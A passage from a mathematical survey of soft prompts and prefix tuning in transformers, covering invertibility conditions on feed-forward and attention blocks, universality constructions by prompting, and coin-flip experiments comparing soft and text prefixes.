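Wang and colleagues call $c < 1$ a mild condition, as do Meyer and colleagues. Both groups cite *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, as evidence that weight matrices in most architectures have small norms. Yet for their own experiment, Wang and colleagues had to rescale $W_1$ and $W_2$ after the default initialisation to bring the product of their norms below 1. PyTorch, which they used, draws the entries of a matrix uniformly between $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For large random matrices of this kind, with a hidden layer four times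 as wide as the columns, the norms are about 1.73 and 0.87. Their product is therefore about 1.5 before any training, which would explain the rescaling.

Measurements of $\|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|$ in trained language models are hard to find, but *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports a closely related measurement of how strongly the feed-forward part $f$ stretches small changes to its input in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The largest singular value of $f$'s derivative matrix, computed at columns that occur while the model runs, exceeded 1 in every layer. The squared stretch, averaged over all directions, exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers. Results for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, were qualitatively the same. A contraction never stretches small changes, so $f$ is not a contraction in any layer of these models.

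These models also use a different feed-forward block, called SwiGLU, which computes

$$f(z) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, z) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, z)\big).$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the formula multiplies two quantities that both grow with $z$, doubling a large column can quadruple the result. No finite $c$ then works for all columns, and the product of two matrix norms isn't the right quantity to check.

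Normalisation can keep columns from merging even when $f$ stretches differences by a factor of more than 1. The real block computes $z + f(N(z))$, where $N$ rescales the column. As Jaca and colleagues point out, RMSNorm divides changes to a column by the root mean square of its entries and removes the part of a change that points along the column. Suppose $f$ stretches differences between normalised columns by at most $K$, with any trained gain included. Among columns whose root mean square is at least $S$, $f(N(z))$ then stretches differences by at most $K/S$. With $K = 5$ and $S = 10$ this bound is 0.5, so no two such columns can merge. With $S = 2$ it is 2.5, which doesn't rule out merging. So the measured stretch of $f$ refutes the condition as the papers state it, but it doesn't show that the real blocks merge columns. Someone with access to the weights would need to compare $K$ with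 the root mean square of the columns in each layer.

Other evidence also gives little reason to expect small norms:

- *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) recommends that a matrix's norm scale with $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$, which keeps the size of the entries stable during training. With a hidden layer four times as wide as the columns, this gives 2 for $W_1$ and 1/2 for $W_2$, up to constant factors. The product is then of order 1, and the constants decide on which side of 1 it falls.
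- *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the total size of $W_{\text{down}}$ in pretrained models rises almost linearly with depth, while fewer directions carry a large share of it. Both trends point to larger norms in later layers.
- *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes layers that greatly shorten unusually long columns, such as layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B. To do this, the layer must add a correction close to $-z$. If the correction were a linear contraction, at least a fraction $1-c$ of the length would remain, so shortening a column a hundredfold would take $c \ge 0.99$. The analysis treats the layer as one matrix, so it does not show how much of the correction comes from the feed-forward block.

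Behrmann and colleagues found that about two thirds of the layers in ordinary residual networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had norms well above 1. The iteration failed completely to recover the photographs from these networks. However, it recovered images of handwritten digits almost exactly from a network trained without enforcing the condition. Enforcing the condition during training made the classifiers invertible, and they performed about as well as ordinary ones.

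The condition $c < 1$ therefore does not seem "mild" for recent language models. The transfer to layer outputs is correct wherever the condition holds, but one should compute the norms before relying on it.

### What holds without an inverse

For any value of $c$, the feed-forward block still cannot raise the dimension of a set, because it stretches distances by a factor of at most $1 + c$. If $N$ balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover the set, then $N$ balls of radius $(1+c)\,\epsilon$ cover its image. A set's dimension describes how quickly $N$ must grow as the balls shrink, and enlarging all the balls by a constant factor doesn't change that rate.

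In BERT-base, for example, the pairs of attention outputs that one prompt can produce for two inputs with the same query token form a set of at most 780 dimensions in a 1,536-dimensional space. The set of layer output pairs therefore also has at most 780 dimensions, and almost every pair of layer targets is unreachable. With ReLU, the feed-forward block consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the reachable set still cannot come arbitrarily close to every point of the larger space. SwiGLU has no single limit on how much it can stretch distances, but it has one on every bounded region, which is enough to keep the dimension from rising.

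The test no longer settles whether a particular target is reachable. Take the one-dimensional block with $W_2 = -2$, which outputs $-|z|$, and suppose that prompts can bring $z$ only to values between 0.5 and 2. The output $-1$ can come from $z = -1$ or $z = 1$. Prompts cannot reach $z = -1$, but they can reach $z = 1$, so the target is reachable. To prove a layer target unreachable, we must exclude every column that leads to it.

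With ReLU, one could in principle list these columns. Fix which hidden units are active, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The block is then linear apart from a constant, and its only candidate is

$$z = (I + W_2 D W_1)^{-1}(y - b_2 - W_2 D b_1).$$

The candidate is valid only if it activates the units marked active in $D$. If $I + W_2 D W_1$ has no inverse, a line or larger flat set of columns may lead to the same output. BERT-base has 3,072 hidden units, so there are far too many activation patterns to check one by one.

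Wang and colleagues' theorem about two inputs requires only that the attention targets leave two dimensions free, so $c < 1$ is not strictly necessary. They illustrate this with a block in which every entry of $W_1$ and $W_2$ is 1 and the biases are zero. This block has two linear pieces, so they allow for two candidates per target. Two targets then have up to four candidates, so they require $d \ge 6$ instead of $d \ge 4$.

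This caution is unnecessary. With $r$ hidden units, the block changes the sum $s$ of a column's entries to $s + rd\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which always increases with $s$. The output therefore determines $s$, and then the whole column, so the block is invertible even when $c = rd$ is large, such as 400 for $d = 10$ and $r = 40$.

### After the first layer

The head-counting argument no longer applies directly in the second layer. By then the shared query token has attended to its own input, so the prompt's average can differ between inputs. The input's columns now also depend on the prompt, so the span to project out changes with the prompt.

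The earlier example shows how much a second layer can help. Without a prompt, the two inputs had first-layer outputs $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and a prompt with attention mass 4 left half of each. If the first two entries of $x_0$ are zero and the feed-forward block changes nothing, the shared token enters the second layer with first two entries $(0.5, 0)$ for one input and $(0, 0.5)$ for the other.

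Suppose the second layer uses these columns directly as queries, and its prefix contains two vectors, with keys $(16,0,0,0)$ and $(0,16,0,0)$ and the two targets as their values. The scores are then 8 and 0, as they were when the inputs ended in different tokens, so with input masses of 4 the errors are again about 0.002, instead of at least 0.71.

Prefix-tuning can insert these two vectors directly. A soft prompt must obtain them from the first layer while leaving the right remainders there, so the example does not prove that a soft prompt can do the same in a given model. But it does show that an impossibility result for one layer does not by itself imply impossibility for two.

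A weaker limit holds at any depth. A soft prompt of $k$ vectors contains $kd$ numbers, and on any bounded region the network can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. As the prompt varies, the outputs for any fixed list of inputs therefore form a set of at most $kd$ dimensions. Specifying a target at one position for each of $n$ inputs takes $nd$ numbers, so when there are more inputs than prompt vectors, almost every list of targets is unreachable. This limit rises with prompt length, unlike the first layer's limit of $d + h$ numbers.

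### Deep models that never merge two inputs

Wang and colleagues also have a result for networks of any depth, their Theorem 4. It states that a transformer is invertible if two conditions hold in every layer:

1. The attention block stretches differences between sequences by a factor strictly below 1.
2. The product $\|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|$ is strictly below 1.

The proof applies the argument for the feed-forward block twice per layer, because attention also sits inside a residual connection. Condition 1 makes $Z + \mathrm{Att}(Z, Z)$ invertible, and condition 2 does the same for the feed-forward block. A composition of invertible maps is invertible, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020).

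If a dataset assigns the same output sequence to two different inputs, an invertible network cannot memorise it, whatever prompt comes before the inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning can at best memorise datasets that come from invertible functions. The theorem gives no reason to think that a prompt can produce every invertible function. The limit applies with or without a prompt, because any network with such weights keeps different inputs apart. Retraining can remove the limit by changing the weights so that they no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

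The theorem concerns the whole output, including the prompt positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, the prompt's columns are the same for both inputs, so equal outputs at the input positions mean equal outputs everywhere. In a model such as BERT, where the prompt can attend to the input, the outputs for two inputs might match at every input position and differ only at the prompt positions. Wang and colleagues address this with a separate bound on how attention responds to the input alone. This bound assumes that differences between the prompt's columns stay within a known multiple of the differences between the input's columns.

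A prompt may still be able to make such a model label two different film reviews "positive", because a classifier uses only the last position and the reviews' columns can remain different everywhere else. Some different inputs must produce the same vector at any single position, since an input of $m$ tokens has $md$ coordinates and no continuous map can send these to $d$ coordinates while keeping all inputs distinct.

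The limit also weakens quickly when outputs only have to be close to the target. Let $a$ and $c$ be the largest factors by which the attention and feed-forward parts of any layer stretch differences between inputs, measured over all entries of the sequence together. After $L$ layers, the outputs for two inputs are at least $(1-a)^L(1-c)^L$ times as far apart as the inputs were, so a shared target must miss one of the outputs by at least half that distance. For 12 layers with $a = c = 0.1$, the factor is 0.08. With $a = c = 0.5$, it is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the two outputs could be practically indistinguishable.

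### How restrictive the attention condition is

To check condition 1, Wang and colleagues bound the stretching factor of a single head by

$$\big(1 + 8\sqrt{m}\,D^2\,\|W_K^\top W_Q\|\big)\,\|W_V\| ,$$

where $m$ is now the length of the whole sequence and $D$ limits the largest singular value of the matrix $[P, X]$. Their proof sets the norm of the matrix of attention weights to 1, but it can reach $\sqrt{m}$ if all tokens attend to the same one. Replacing the 1 in the bound by $\sqrt{m}$ repairs the proof, and it rarely matters because the other term is usually much larger.

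Published norms indicate roughly how large the bracket is. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* reports that the smallest query–key norm in any layer is 2.4 for Mistral-7B, 55.8 for GPT-2 XL, 134.4 for Llama-2-13B and 264.6 for Llama-2-70B. Even with Mistral-7B's norm, the most favourable of these, the bracket is at least 220,000 for 1,000 tokens, columns of length 64 and the usual scaling by $\sqrt{128}$. $W_V$ and the output map together would therefore have to shrink vectors by more than that factor. A sharper bound, which Meyer and colleagues take from Castin and colleagues, still gives about 95,000. Both figures are rough because the norms were measured for whole layers instead of single heads.

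These bounds describe the worst case, so large values do not prove that the condition fails. Jaca and colleagues measured the stretch of the attention part directly and found it above 1 in every layer. It grew roughly with the square root of the sequence length, consistent with the bounds. As with the feed-forward part, they measured attention separately from normalisation, and normalisation may reduce the stretch of the complete block.

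Experiments that limit a transformer's sensitivity to its input also suggest that the conditions are hard to meet. If every block met them, no block could more than double a distance. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models without normalisation and with a proven limit on how much the whole network can stretch a difference. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the limit rise to $10^{264}$, or 877 doublings.

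That number comes from multiplying worst cases together, and the trained model was far below it. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The comparison with Theorem 4 is also only approximate, because Newhouse and colleagues changed the residual connections. Still, there is not yet a competitive model whose blocks all provably satisfy the two conditions.

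None of this shows that deep transformers merge inputs. Jaca and colleagues followed small changes to one token's column through the complete layers. The changes grew rapidly, stayed roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrank towards the end, but they did not vanish. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to the original change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This result covers only small neighbourhoods, but it is consistent with a network that keeps nearby inputs distinct without meeting either condition. Whether different prompts always lead to different hidden states is a separate question, which matters most for text prompts.

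### The experiments on prompt size

The theorem needs a limit on the size of the prompt because dot-product attention has no finite stretching factor over all possible columns. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that training escapes this limit by making prompts larger. They trained a prompt of ten vectors for LLaMA 7B, starting from the embeddings of the first ten tokens in the vocabulary. The tasks were RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and English-to-French translation with 100 examples. On both tasks, the largest singular value of the prompt matrix rose until the loss stopped falling.

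This is weak evidence for their explanation. They did not check whether LLaMA meets the conditions of Theorem 4, and they did not train a prompt with its size held fixed for comparison. Normalisation could also explain the growth. LLaMA rescales each column before attention, so the first layer's keys and values barely depend on a prompt vector's length. Gradient steps that come through this route are therefore at right angles to the vector, which always makes it longer. A vector of length 1 that takes 100 such steps of length 1 ends up with a length of about 10, even if its length has no effect on the task. This account is only approximate, because the residual connection carries the unscaled vector to later layers and their optimiser, Adam, does not follow the gradient exactly.

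Wang and colleagues' experiment with one small layer, in which longer prompts eventually stopped helping, is more convincing because they made sure that $c < 1$ held. After rescaling the weights, they built the pairs of inputs by inverting the feed-forward block with 5,000 steps of the iteration. A LoRA update on the same data brought the mean squared error below $10^{-10}$. They leave open how to extend their two-input construction to several layers and how to tighten the bounds for attention.

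## Transformers for which a prompt can produce any function

The limits so far apply to a transformer whose weights are given. A prompt can do far more if the weights are chosen with prompting in mind. Some transformers can approximate any function in a very large class when given the right prompt, a property called universality. In its definition, the class of functions and the permitted error are chosen first, then the transformer, then the function, and last the prompt. The same transformer must therefore work for every function in the class, but a smaller permitted error may require a different transformer.

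### A prompt that contains a lookup table

The universality theorem of Wang and colleagues covers functions that turn a sequence of $m$ columns, with entries between 0 and 1, into another such sequence. The functions must be continuous, with outputs that change at most $L$ times as much as the inputs. The error $\epsilon$ is an average over all inputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Round every entry down to a multiple of $\delta$. This leaves $N = \delta^{-dm}$ different inputs. On these inputs a function is a table with $N$ rows, each of which lists one of $N$ rounded outputs, so there are $N^N$ possible tables. A small enough $\delta$ keeps the rounding error below $\epsilon/2$.
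2. Give each table its own prompt. If prompt entries are also multiples of $\delta$, there are $\delta^{-dk}$ prompts of $k$ vectors, which is enough when $k \ge m\,\delta^{-dm}$.
3. Build a transformer that takes the prompt and the input together and returns the output that the prompt's table lists for that input. Feed-forward layers round the entries, attention layers give every possible sequence a number of its own, and more feed-forward layers turn each number into the right output.

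The required prompt length equals the length of the full table, which has $N$ rows of $m$ columns. For functions of one number, with $d = m = L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, there are 10 rounded inputs and $10^{10}$ possible tables. A prompt of ten vectors, each with ten possible values, can specify any of these tables.

The network is much larger than the prompt. Its last stage handles every combination of prompt and input as a separate case, and the number of feed-forward layers grows in proportion to the number of cases. This small example has $10^{11}$ cases. For an input of one column with 768 entries, even the prompt would need $10^{768}$ vectors.

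These lengths depend on the rounding. A real number has unlimited digits, so a single prompt entry could in principle store the whole table. A required prompt length therefore means little without a limit on the precision of the entries or on how sharply the network responds to them.

### The same table with one attention layer

In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, Hu and colleagues use the same kind of table but need only one attention layer, with one head of size one. The rest of the network can be either on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{d(k+m)}$ feed-forward layers with four hidden units each, or two feed-forward layers with a number of hidden units on that same order.

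The attention layer makes sequences distinguishable by giving each token an output column that depends on the whole sequence, so the same token gets different columns in different contexts. The feed-forward layers then map each column to its required output. Hu and colleagues prove a minimum gap between distinct columns, but it shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of distinct tokens. With 100 distinct tokens, the gap in their formula is below $e^{-500{,}000{,}000}$ unless the other factors are unusually favourable. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below $e^{-745}$.

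In the notation used here, the prompt length at which the construction works is

$$k \ge m\left(\frac{2L\,(dm)^{1/p}}{\epsilon}\right)^{dm},$$

where $p$ says which norm measures the error ($p = 2$ is ordinary distance). Meyer and colleagues calculated what this means for a dataset of just two input–output pairs, each two tokens long. They took $d = 768$ from BERT-base, $L = 1$, ordinary distance and a permitted error of 30, which is about the length of the longest embedded vector in that model. They concluded that the prompt would have to be longer than $10^{10^{640}}$.

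That figure seems too high. The bracket is about 2.61, and its 1,536th power is about $10^{640.7}$. The counting argument multiplies this number by $m = 2$, which gives a length of about $10^{641}$. Raising 2 to that number, instead of multiplying it by 2, gives $10^{10^{640}}$.

Both numbers are impossibly large, but they measure the construction, not the difficulty of the task. The construction stores a complete function to reproduce two of its values. In the theorem's setting, all target entries lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always outputs 0.5 would miss any target by at most 19.6 and can keep the error under 30 without a prompt.

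Hu and colleagues prove that the number of prompt vectors in the length condition is enough for their construction. They do not prove that memorisation requires that many, although they call the condition a lower bound. Wang and Lin's construction for memorising datasets needs far fewer vectors.

### A prompt that describes a neural network

A table takes no advantage of regularities in the function it stores. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead use the prompt to describe a small neural network. A fixed transformer reads this description and runs the network by generating new columns one after another, which hold the results of the described network's successive layers.

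The prompt length now depends on how smooth the function is. For $r$-times differentiable functions of $q$ variables, on the order of $\epsilon^{-q/(2r)}$ prompt vectors are enough to reach error $\epsilon$. With four variables and an error of 0.01, this is 10,000 vectors for $r = 1$ and 100 for $r = 2$, up to a constant factor. By comparison, a table with 100 steps per variable would have $10^8$ rows.

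Unlike a language model, the transformer feeds each generated column back as a vector, without first turning it into a word, and uses ReLU instead of softmax in its attention. Without softmax, the attention on the prompt and the input no longer adds up to a fixed total, so the mixture identity does not apply.

Nakada and colleagues also show that, with a special activation function in the first layer, a fixed number of prompt vectors is enough to reach any accuracy. The entries of those vectors need more digits as the permitted error shrinks, because a fixed number of vectors with limited precision can specify only finitely many functions.

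### The prefix as a function of the query

Softmax attention can also read a table directly, without a huge feed-forward part that treats every entry as a separate case. The average value $b$ that a prefix contributes to a head depends on the query $x$, so the prefix defines a function of the query:

$$b(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}} .$$

If vector $j$ has by far the highest score whenever the query is near some point $x_j$, then $b(x)$ is close to that vector's value $v_j$ there. The vector acts like a table entry, with its key as the address and its value as the content.

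Petrov and colleagues proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with their earlier argument that a prefix can only bias an attention head, because the bias may vary with the query. For functions of a whole sequence, their proof requires a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence's length. According to Nakada and colleagues, the prompt length in this result grows as $1/\epsilon$ raised to a power of order $q^2$, where $q$ is the number of variables.

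These theorems mostly concern continuous functions. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as unexplored.

A standard method from statistics makes the idea concrete. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, estimates a function from examples $(x_j, y_j)$. It averages the $y_j$ with weights that decrease with the distance from $x$ to $x_j$, usually $e^{-\|x - x_j\|^2/(2w^2)}$. The bandwidth $w$ determines how quickly they decrease. The exponent expands to

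$$-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2w^2} + \frac{x^\top x_j}{w^2} - \frac{\|x_j\|^2}{2w^2} .$$

The first term is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The rest is a dot product with $x$ plus a constant, a form that attention scores can take.

For a one-dimensional example, embed the input $x$ as the column $(x, 1, 0)$. Let the score of a column be its dot product with the query's column, and let its value be its third entry. A prompt vector for the example $(x_j, y_j)$ is then

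$$p_j = \left(\frac{x_j}{w^2},\; -\frac{x_j^2}{2w^2} + \beta,\; y_j\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ raises the scores of all prompt vectors equally. It is needed because the input token also attends to itself, with score $x^2 + 1$ and value 0, which pulls the output towards zero.

Let the target be $|x|$ between −1 and 1. If the examples are at −1, 0 and 1, with $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, the prompt vectors are $(-4, 3, 1)$, $(0, 5, 0)$ and $(4, 3, 1)$. The last column of the table uses nine evenly spaced examples and $w = 0.125$.

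| Input $x$ | Target | Three vectors, $\beta = 0$ | Three vectors, $\beta = 5$ | Nine vectors, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Length of the longest vector | | 4.6 | 5.1 | 69.5 |

The value 0.07 in the first row is close to its target only because the input's attention to itself happens to move the output toward that target. With other values $y_j$, the same addresses would store a different function.

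The nine vectors are more accurate but much longer. Dividing the bandwidth by four multiplies the first entry by sixteen. The derivative of $b(x)$ shows why some growth is unavoidable. In one dimension, the slope of $b$ is the covariance between the prompt's values and its keys (here the first entries), computed with the attention weights. A covariance is at most half the range of one quantity times half the range of the other. For the three vectors, this gives a slope of at most $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. A limit on the length of prompt vectors therefore limits how steep $b$ can be, however many vectors the prompt has.

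### Random weights are enough

Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the weights do not have to be designed for this purpose. They study one softmax head with no feed-forward block, residual connection or normalisation. The input is a single point $x$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ coordinates, embedded as $(x, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the output is one number.

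Let $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, so that the score of a prompt vector $p_j$ is the query's column times $M p_j$. Let $M_x$ be the first $d_{\text{in}}$ rows of $M$, let $m_1^\top$ be the next row, and let $u^\top p_j$ be the output that the model reads from $p_j$. To imitate the kernel average, $p_j$ must satisfy

$$M_x\, p_j = \frac{x_j}{w^2}, \qquad m_1^\top p_j = -\frac{\|x_j\|^2}{2w^2} + \beta, \qquad u^\top p_j = y_j .$$

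This is a system of $d_{\text{in}} + 2$ linear equations for the $d$ entries of $p_j$. It has a solution whenever its rows are linearly independent, and Hsu and Lai choose the shortest solution. They solve a separate system for each prompt vector, which requires no search or training. Independently drawn Gaussian weights make the rows linearly independent with probability one, because a random row almost never lies in the span of the others. Hsu and Lai prove that this also holds when the embedding and the output map are random too.

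Trained weights can also meet the condition. But if a head's queries and keys have 64 entries, $M$ has rank at most 64, so the first two groups of equations can be independent only for inputs with at most 63 coordinates.

The input's attention to itself causes the only difference between the head's output and the kernel average. With $n$ prompt vectors and inputs no longer than $R$, the squared difference is at most of order

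$$\frac{1}{n^2 e^{2\beta}}\, e^{3R^2/w^2} .$$

A larger $\beta$ makes it as small as one likes. Known results about kernel averages then determine how well the prompted model approximates the function. Suppose that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $q$, and that the function satisfies $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|^\alpha$ with $\alpha \le 1$. If the examples are randomly placed and noisy, the expected squared error falls as

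$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + q)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, no method can do better in general with $n$ noisy examples, so this rate reflects the shortage of data as much as any weakness of prompting. With $\alpha = 1$ and $q = 2$, a tenfold reduction in squared error takes 100 times as many prompt vectors. With $q = 10$, it takes a million times as many. The dimension of the surface sets the rate, even if the inputs have many more coordinates.

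### The trade-off between length, size and width

To reach this rate, the bandwidth must shrink as the prompt gets longer, so the vectors must grow. Hsu and Lai choose $w = n^{-1/(2\alpha+q)}$ and let $\beta$ grow in proportion to $1/w^2$. With $\alpha = 1$, $q = 2$ and $R = 1$, a prompt of 10,000 vectors has $w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 150$, before any adjustment for the random weights. The factor $e^{150}$ is about $10^{65}$.

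How long the vectors must be depends on the width $d$ of the model:

| Weights | Bound on the length of a prompt vector, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Fixed, any that satisfy the rank condition | $n^{2/(2\alpha+q)}$ |
| Random attention weights | $n^{2/(2\alpha+q)}/\sqrt{d} + 1$ |
| All weights random | $n^{2/(2\alpha+q)}/d + \sqrt{d}$ |

A wider model spreads the same few equations over more entries, so each vector can be shorter. If the embedding is random too, the input's attention to itself grows very quickly with width, and suppressing it requires a larger $\beta$. This produces the term $\sqrt{d}$, so beyond a certain width the vectors get longer again.

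The benefit of width depends on weight entries having variance 1 however wide the model is, whereas standard initialisation uses a variance of about $1/d$. With random attention weights of the standard variance, the paper's intermediate bounds give vectors whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Normalisation gives columns this length too, but the bounds also multiply this length by $n^{2/(2\alpha+q)}$. A model that normalises its columns may therefore be unable to use a bandwidth as small as the theorem needs.

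Large scores also take longer to process. Assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, Hu and colleagues prove that computing attention accurately over a prompt and input cannot in general take much less than quadratic time once the entries of the queries, keys and values exceed roughly the square root of the logarithm of the total length. They also show that almost linear time is possible for smaller entries.

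Hsu and Lai tested the construction on functions on the surface of a sphere, where $q = 2$. The target was a random mixture of smooth wave patterns with a maximum of about 2.6, and the examples had noise of up to 1 in either direction. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, mostly with $d = 256$. The prompted model was almost indistinguishable from the kernel average, and its squared error fell at about the predicted rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The lengths of the prompt vectors also matched the predictions, including when all weights were random, where the lengths fell and then rose as width increased.

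They also compared the calculated prompts with trained prompts and trained weights. With random attention weights and a fixed embedding, a trained prompt improved slightly faster than the calculated one as the prompts got longer. Training the weights behind a fixed random prompt also worked very well. Training the weights without a prompt left the squared error near 1, because a softmax head given one token can only compute a linear function plus a constant.

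When all weights were random, however, training failed to find a useful prompt, although the prompt calculated from a formula still worked. Hsu and Lai attribute the failure to scores too large for gradient methods.

The paper concludes that pretraining is "optional" for this kind of approximation. The prompt in its construction contains an example of the function for every relevant region of the input space, and the network only interpolates between these examples. A short prompt that makes a language model translate or write a program contains far less than a complete set of examples, so the ability to do these tasks has to come from the weights.

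### Why this does not contradict the impossibility results

The impossibility results for one layer concern inputs that share a query token and therefore have the same $b$. In Hsu and Lai's setting the query is the entire input, so different inputs always have different queries, and $b(x)$ can differ between them as much as the prompt vectors allow. A prefix can therefore act very differently on different queries, but it has much less flexibility when inputs share one. Controlling a function of a whole sequence this way requires earlier layers that make the queries differ, which is consistent with the growing depth in Petrov and colleagues' construction.

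Hu and colleagues use only one attention layer, and their inputs may share a query token. Their head has size one, so at a given query token the prompt affects the output only through two numbers, the average $b$ and the attention mass $Z_P$. These two numbers must identify the right table among astronomically many, and the inputs' own contributions, however small, must identify the row. The attention layer only has to produce a different result for every combination of table and row, because the feed-forward part has weights chosen to map each result to the target. To do this, the feed-forward part must greatly amplify tiny differences, which the assumptions of Wang and colleagues' impossibility theorem rule out.

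The remaining conflict disappears because the definition of universality lets the transformer depend on $\epsilon$. For a fixed transformer, almost every long list of targets lies outside the low-dimensional set that prompts can reach. But such a set can still pass within $\epsilon$ of every target, as a long thread can pass close to every point in a room. Universality requires only this, and a smaller $\epsilon$ permits a new transformer whose reachable set passes closer to every target. Likewise, the memory limits that Meyer and colleagues derive assume a fixed transformer and a maximum length for its vectors, whereas the universality theorems let the network, the prompt or the vectors grow as needed.

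### Soft prefixes in trained and untrained networks

None of these theorems shows what a prompt can do in a network that has learned some tasks by ordinary training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested this on a problem where the best possible predictions can be calculated. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability $(a+1)/(n+2)$ after $a$ heads in $n$ flips.

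The transformer had one attention layer with four heads, a feed-forward block and columns of 128 entries. The researchers then froze it and trained a prefix of six vectors, or 768 numbers, for a new task. They used 1,000 training steps with 256 sequences of 50 coin flips each, repeated the tuning ten times, and tested the results on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. The score was the total prediction error beyond that of a predictor that knows the coin.

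In one task every sequence came from a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. The soft prefix made the trained transformer optimal, and its predictions stayed good well beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. None of the 64 possible text prefixes of six flips did as well. Under Laplace's rule, a prefix of one head and five tails gives a prediction of $2/8 = 0.25$, but it counts as only six flips, so chance runs in the data soon move the prediction. A soft prefix can put the network into a state that no six flips produce.

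In the other task, each sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, whose heads probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8. The soft prefix improved the trained transformer's predictions but did not make them optimal, and extending it to 25 vectors helped only marginally. Full retraining and LoRA both produced optimal predictions.

A prefix can be treated as imaginary earlier flips. These can concentrate the predictor's distribution around one probability of heads, but not on exactly two. Suppose a sequence begins with six heads and two tails. The evidence favours the 0.8 coin by 256 to 1, so the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is 0.798. Without a prefix, Laplace's rule gives 0.70. A prefix of three heads and three tails lowers the estimate to 0.625. A prefix of six heads raises it to 0.81, which is close, but if the sequence instead begins with two heads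 and six tails, the same prefix gives 0.56 when the best estimate is 0.202.

Genewein and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor with text prefixes. If the predictor starts with a uniform belief about the coin, its belief has a single peak after any sequence of flips. The proof does not cover soft prefixes, because they don't correspond to any sequence of flips. Soft prefixes failed in an experiment with one small network and one training procedure, and a better search might still find one that works. The experiment does show that the limit for text can persist in practice even when the prompt vectors can take any value.

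The researchers ran the same test on a transformer with random weights. A soft prefix of six vectors brought its predictions close to optimal on the two-coin mixture and on coins with uniformly random probabilities, but they deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips, the length used in tuning. Soft prefixes had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. Like the theorem about random weights, this suggests that attention itself gives prompts much of their flexibility. But the untrained transformer's prefix was apparently a solution specific to sequences of the tuned length, whereas the trained network had a general method of prediction that a prefix could steer.

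The advantage of soft over text prefixes may also be larger here than in a language model. The experiment has only two tokens, embedded by a linear map, so every mixture of them lies in a two-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space. When Genewein and colleagues restricted the trainable vectors to that subspace, the prefix no longer reached the optimum on the single coin. In large language models, the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of entries in a column.

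The same paper describes ideal predictors that a prefix can steer to any mixture of coins. One is built on the assumption that every sequence begins with a program specifying how the remaining flips are distributed, so a prefix only has to contain the right program. This resembles the universality constructions, in which the weights treat the prompt as a table or a description of a network. Genewein and colleagues call such a predictor artificial. They also consider Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical ideal that gives some weight to every computable pattern, and show that prompts can bring it as close as desired to any computable distribution. The prompts in that proof are increasingly long samples from the target distribution. They may be extremely long, and whether short prompts would suffice is an open problem.

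## How long an output a prompt of given length can force

Forcing text is much easier than forcing exact vectors, because each token only needs the highest score at its position. A prompt of $k$ vectors fails for almost every list of more than $k$ exact target vectors, but a single vector can force hundreds of tokens. The main limit on the length of text is then the number of different prompts a computer can represent.

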